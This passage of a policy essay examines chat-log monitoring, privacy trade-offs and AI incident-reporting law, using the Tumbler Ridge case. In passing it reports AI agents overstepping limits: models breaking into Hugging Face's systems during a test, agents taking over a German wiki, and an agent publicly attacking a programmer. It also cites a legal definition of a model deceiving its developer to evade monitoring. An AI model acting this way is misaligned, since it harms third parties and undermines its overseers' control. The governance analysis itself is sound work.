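Privacy can also serve the company's own interests. OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the attacker's chat history, according to the province's attorney general (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). It also challenged in court the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In early December, a California judge ordered the release of the conversations (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). They should help the public judge whether OpenAI's decision in June 2025 was reasonable, since people have so far had to rely largely on the company's account.

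### Who watches, and how much

People with access to records may misuse them. A Kansas police lieutenant tracked his estranged wife with licence-plate cameras that his department had for fighting crime. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency told the Senate about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused its surveillance systems, often to spy on partners. Some came to light only because the employees confessed, so there were probably others. Chat logs can reveal more than a car's movements, including a person's illnesses, debts, affairs and political doubts, and a government could use them to find its critics.

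The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a case for extensive monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been useful or had mixed effects, but one day we may draw a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from ordinary materials. We could not uninvent such a technology, and among billions of people some would want to use it.

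Ordinary policing would not be enough. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, there would be about 8,000 of them worldwide, and stopping 99.9% would still leave eight attacks. Bostrom therefore imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software looks for signs of a forbidden weapon and alerts human officers. He presents this as an illustration of what safety might require in such a world, and warns that the same system could entrench a tyranny.

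Civil libertarians regard that last risk as decisive. A government that can see everything can stop its opponents from organising, and the system will still be there when a worse government takes over. The people it harms may have no safe way to complain. A permanent tyranny would itself be a catastrophe, so a small chance of one should be weighed against a small chance of mass death. Universal monitoring also harms people immediately, whereas the black ball may never be drawn.

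Much of the disagreement depends on whether a dangerous technology has a bottleneck. Building a nuclear weapon takes enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can watch a few facilities and leave everyone else alone. Similarly, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders. Bostrom's argument for mass surveillance is strongest where no such bottleneck exists. Nobody has shown that we are in that situation, so for now it is better to monitor the bottlenecks we have than to build a system that watches everyone. If a cheap weapon of mass destruction did appear, his argument would be much harder to reject.

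### Driving harmful use out of sight

A company that hosts a model can monitor only the people who use that model, and someone who fears detection can switch to an open-weight one.

Stricter monitoring can therefore catch fewer people. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a hosted chatbot and the company catches 60% of them, or 600. It then tightens its monitoring and catches 80% of those who remain, but 300 have moved to an open-weight model. It now catches 560. If s₁ is the share caught before, s₂ the share caught afterwards, and m the share who leave, the change catches more people only when:

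(1 − m) × s₂ > s₁

In this example, the company is worse off once more than a quarter leave. The most careful criminals will probably leave first, and they may also be the most dangerous.

Driving criminals from hosted models to open-weight ones still does some good if the open-weight models are weaker or harder to use, since some attacks will then fail or never start. This advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve. Legitimate users leave too, including hospitals and law firms that cannot let outsiders see their files, and they lose the hosted product's safeguards. Police could help measure the shift by recording which models are on the computers they seize from suspects. A rising share of open-weight models in fraud or hacking cases would suggest that criminals were switching, though the share would also rise if everyone were using such models more.

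### Designs that reduce the cost

No single design protects people against every danger, and each makes some harms harder to detect.

| Design | Main protection | Cost to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Readers see only large groups | Single cases and small groups disappear |
| Differential privacy | Limits what anyone can learn from the results about one conversation | Many topics disappear, probably rare ones first |
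| Separated powers | The body that runs the detector does not hold the records | The holder may ignore a flag, and patterns across holders are harder to see |
| Deletion | Later thieves, courts and governments find nothing | Slow patterns and late discoveries are lost |
| Outside audit | Someone independent can find unfair rules and wrong decisions | Little, but more people read private material |

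Aggregation and differential privacy work best for published research, which does not need to identify anyone. Investigators looking for a particular attacker need identifiable records, so the other three designs matter more for their work.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so deletion after 30 days would have been far too early. Companies usually keep flagged material longer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lets the company keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, even under a zero-retention agreement. But since most flags for rare dangers are wrong, this rule mainly prolongs the storage of innocent people's conversations. A company could instead delete a conversation once a reviewer has cleared it, and keep only a note of the decision and the reason. This would make it harder to reconsider old cases, which Solomon asked OpenAI to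 do, so the company might keep a small random sample of cleared conversations for auditors.

Auditors need to see decisions as well as rules. By April 2026 Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of what the minister called OpenAI's "protocols" (meadowlakeNOW, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). The institute can learn from these when OpenAI is supposed to call the police, but it would have to read a sample of cases to check whether OpenAI follows its rules, including accounts that the company banned without a referral. Someone outside the organization also needs to read the logs of who opened which conversation. For example, a complete log of a police officer's searches does little to help a woman he is following if only his department reads it, and only after she complains.

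## Who must report, and what follows an alarm

OpenAI had warning signs about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but it used its own threshold to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. Detection prevents harm only if someone has a duty to respond, enough information to choose a response, and the power to carry it out, and often no single organisation has all three.

### Where an alarm can stop

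Suppose an update makes a health chatbot more likely to tell people with chest pain to rest, and the developer's monitoring software detects the change. Five steps still have to follow the alarm before patients are any safer.

1. Someone at the developer has to take charge of the problem. If nobody has the authority to reverse an update, the alarm may go no further than an internal chart.
2. Staff have to find out whether anyone was hurt. They have the conversations, but hospitals know what happened to the patients.
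3. The company has to decide whether the law requires a report. If the legal definition requires an injury and staff know of none, the alarm can stop here.
4. An authority has to read the report and act on it. If an EU country's regulator suspects a fault in a product like ChatGPT, it has to ask the EU's AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to reply that it will or won't.
5. Someone has to change the product, which is possible only if there is an operator who controls it.

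Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must say who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

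One real alarm reached the fourth step in 2026. OpenAI filed a serious incident report under the AI Act after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required the report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) treats the incident as reportable but warns that future ones may not be. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If specialists disagree about whether a break-in at another company must be reported, engineers will struggle to know what to report about subtler incidents.

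### What the law requires

The AI Act has separate duties for systems and for models. *High-risk* systems include software that screens job applicants and AI in some medical devices. Article 72 requires providers of these systems to keep collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform after release, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. ChatGPT is usually not a high-risk system, even when people ask it about chest pain, so OpenAI's duties come mainly from Article 55.

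A *serious incident* is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 uses a narrower term, *critical safety incident*, for four kinds of event. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list them:

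- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

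New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | No automatic publication |
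| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents; the Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | No automatic publication |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
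| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new state office, DIGIT | Annual report |

The Code mentions cybersecurity breaches, which seems to fit the Hugging Face case, but the Act's own definition does not mention them. Because nobody was injured, California's definition probably would not cover the case unless the models had also deceived OpenAI.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows in January 2027. On 8 July 2026 the European Union postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, which would have applied from 2 August. They now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

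The amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists them as applicable to AI in regulated products since August 2026. But it did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the two articles probably bind no one until those rules apply. Even then, the Act will cover most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

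The technical standards were not ready, which was one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one standard. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025, but guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027, three months before the first providers will need it.

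### Harms that nobody has to report

None of these laws requires a company to report that its chatbot has made a million people slightly lonelier, that employers are hiring fewer beginners because of its product, or that doctors are ordering one extra test for every 37 visits. These harms can't be tied to an incident on a particular date, and no single victim may be hurt badly enough to meet a legal threshold. Similarly, if a thousand people each lose €200 to a scam, they lose €200,000 in total, but no single loss would normally count as serious harm to property.

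Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to covering diffuse harms. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess their risks to society each year, including risks to elections and mental health, and to pay for independent audits. The July amendment makes these assessments the starting point for judging AI built into such platforms. They could cover a chatbot inside a social network, but the platforms write them themselves, and yearly assessments are slow to reveal harm.

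The American laws also leave out most models. They define a frontier model largely by the computing power used to train it, so they don't cover smaller models, even those with access to a bank account or a hospital's records. They also leave out most near misses. Under SB 53, a developer whose model is stolen doesn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until it leads to death or injury, and by then the thief may have had the model for months.

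### Testing the rules on real incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) looked for signs that companies had complied with such rules. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases they considered less relevant. They then used software to search reports of the remaining 480 incidents for keywords suggesting compliance with provisions of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary NIST framework.

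In 77.1% of incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Among incidents that seemed serious enough to require a report under Article 73, 82.9% showed no evidence of one. Companies recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of incidents, usually after the harm had occurred and outsiders had put pressure on them.

These figures do not show how many companies broke the law. The duties for high-risk systems did not apply during most or all of the period, many incidents happened outside the EU, and confidential reports to regulators seldom appear in news articles. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence may reflect missing documents, but still call the 77.1% a rate of non-compliance.

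The researchers also compared incidents by who detected them. Of the 24 that companies detected themselves, 21 (87.5%) showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with about 24 (5.3%) of the 456 that outsiders detected. Much of this gap follows from the definition, because the researchers used the way an incident was detected as part of their evidence of monitoring, and a company that finds its own fault must have been monitoring something. They do warn that the group of 24 is small and that well-run companies may be better at everything.

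Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI that better indicates what internal monitoring misses. People reported 38.3% of incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest.

Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and tested them on ten cases. The criteria include whether AI contributed, whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, how severe and reversible the harm is, and whether it crosses borders. Some events, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, trigger escalation before any harm occurs.

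| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate | A state-backed hacking campaign that used Claude Code; sexualised images made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; two Russian propaganda operations |
| Alert | An exposed database of AI agents' login credentials; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard | An alleged poison plot with no confirmed use of AI; military targeting; OpenAI's failure to warn the police about a future school shooter |

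The last case did not meet the criteria because AI had not helped cause the shooting; it had only given the company a chance to foresee it. So even criteria designed to cover more than current laws do would have excluded the Tumbler Ridge alarm.

Ten cases are too few to estimate how often the criteria fail, and the people who wrote the criteria also applied them. Two verdicts depended heavily on judgement. The Grok images and the psychological harm, which fell short of the required severity in every category, passed only after the researchers grouped many small harms and judged them as a whole. Gomez and colleagues concede that other assessors might well have disagreed.

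Still, legislators could fix one fault found in this exercise. SB 53 defines a catastrophe in terms of a single incident and has no rule for adding incidents together. The EU requires banks and other financial companies to combine computer failures that share a root cause, and it sets measurable thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption. A similar rule for AI could treat all the bad replies caused by one model update as one incident.

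Regulators would also have to agree on how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, or when an incident ends. The Commission's draft form has a field for the end date but doesn't specify whether this is the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The form also focuses on harm to users, although the victim of a deepfake is usually not a user of the tool that made it. The OECD's proposed form covers other groups.

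### When there is an operator to call

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber immediately suspended all its self-driving operations, several states investigated, and other companies became more cautious. Abraham and colleagues attribute this response to the industry's structure, in which a few identifiable companies run fleets under government permits. Reported incidents returned to their usual level within a year. News-based counts are a poor measure of how safe the cars are, but suspending a fleet does prevent it from causing crashes during the suspension.

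Thousands of copies of deepfake tools had spread before any authority took responsibility for them. No company can recall them, and most of their users are anonymous. The researchers estimate that deepfake risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok restricted deepfakes in August 2020. It did not fall after broader measures such as the AI Act, and sometimes it rose. They conclude that rules work when they apply to a platform that can enforce them.

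That is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. The database had very few deepfake incidents in 2020, so a handful of cases could produce a large change. Governments also tend to pass broad laws while a problem is growing, so a further rise does not show that those laws failed.

Authorities can also control some deepfakes more easily than others. One company runs Grok, so a regulator could order the company to block sexualised images of real people. For tools that run on private computers, authorities can turn to the businesses a criminal still needs. An app store can remove an app, and a bank can delay a large first payment to an unfamiliar account. An alarm about deepfake fraud should therefore go to banks as well as AI developers.

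### Agreeing the response in advance

There is good reason to settle the response to an alarm beforehand, while nobody knows which product it will concern, because afterwards a company knows exactly how much a suspension would cost. Ziosi and colleagues describe standard risk management as setting the criteria for acceptable risk before measuring the risk. The World Health Organization's rules also settle the response in advance for some diseases. A country must notify the organization of even a single case of smallpox.

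The AI Act already contains one such rule, for high-risk systems that companies test in real-world conditions. Under Article 60, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that finds a serious incident must reduce the danger immediately or else suspend or end the test. It must also have a procedure for recalling the system.

Continuing harms need a different trigger, because some harm is always present. Gomez and colleagues borrow one from banks, which monitor fraud losses and escalate when the losses exceed an agreed tolerance. They would first standardise the definitions of harm, then have companies measure harms continuously, and only then set thresholds.

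Suppose clinicians review the health chatbot's responses to 2,000 apparent emergencies a week, and the chatbot normally fails to urge immediate care in 2% of them, or 40. The developer and regulator agree that if failures exceed 60 in a week, the developer will restore the previous version within two days. If the failure rate stays at 2%, chance alone will set off this alarm less than once a decade. If an update doubles the rate to 4%, the alarm has about a 99% chance of going off in the first full week. Restoring an old version takes little work and is easy to reverse, so it doesn't require proof that a patient died.

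Abraham and colleagues similarly link their phases to responses, from closer monitoring of rare harms to audits and sustained enforcement for endemic ones. But their automatic method performed so badly on self-driving cars that it should not trigger any response on its own.

The main objection is that governments tend to relax or postpone thresholds when they are about to take effect. The EU postponed its high-risk rules less than four weeks before they would have applied. It had a practical reason, since the standards were missing, but governments will often have a practical reason to delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained time. Raposo considers the Act's demands excessive and wanted lawmakers to fix them, so even critics of strict rules can dislike a postponement.

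A company can also avoid a threshold without changing it if the evidence on whether it has been crossed is unclear, as it is for Anthropic's threshold on AI research. An agreement should therefore specify in advance who decides in such cases.

Some relaxations are justified, for example when a threshold keeps producing false alarms. A sensible safeguard is to apply any new threshold only to future alarms and to publish the reasons for the change. If a company under investigation offers a commitment, the AI Office can make it binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. The company could then no longer drop the commitment on its own, though legislators could still change the law.

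### Mandatory, voluntary and independent reports

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that developers see most dangers first and have the least reason to tell anyone. If reporting is voluntary, the company that searches hardest for faults will appear to have the most.

Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. Sidhu and colleagues note that this could reveal harms that look trivial one at a time, but would burden companies and authorities. The burden could be large. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that there were 126,000 bad chatbot conversations about self-harm in the US in December 2025, and reading them at ten minutes each would take about 130 full-time staff. For frequent harms, a monthly count and a random sample would be more useful than individual reports.

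A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. The deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that never searches its records has little to report. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring regular searches and punishing a failure to search more heavily than a high number of reported incidents.

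Voluntary reporting suits near misses, where the aim is to learn. International aviation rules call for investigating near misses without assigning blame, which makes it safer for people to admit mistakes. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face case may be an example of voluntary reporting, if Hennis is right, though OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret because the victim was another technology company. When OpenAI's agents took over an old German wiki, the public apparently did not find out for many months.

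Companies can reasonably ask for some secrecy, since a detailed report can teach others how to repeat an attack. California publishes only anonymised totals. This protects the companies, but a hospital reading the totals will not learn which chatbot gave dangerous advice. Authorities could instead name the product and describe the fault, as they do with car recalls, once the developer has fixed it.

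Independent reports can cover what developers cannot see. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No developer would see such a worm in its own records. Matias and Zhang want New York to judge risk by an AI system's autonomy, tools and setting as well as the computing power behind it, and to collect reports from everyone in the supply chain. They also call for common standards, cheaper ways to report, and rules on investigators' conflicts of interest.

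Nobody has tested whether the kind of system their memo proposes would find more serious faults or mostly collect complaints that no one can check. Outsiders often lack the technical knowledge to describe what went wrong, and they almost never have the logs, but they do know what happened afterwards. For example, a cardiologist may notice that three patients sought care late after asking the same chatbot about chest pain.

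The EU has some of the powers needed to connect the two. For products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office can act on a complaint, order the company to keep relevant data, and inspect its records. It would have to act quickly, because some companies delete conversations after 30 days.
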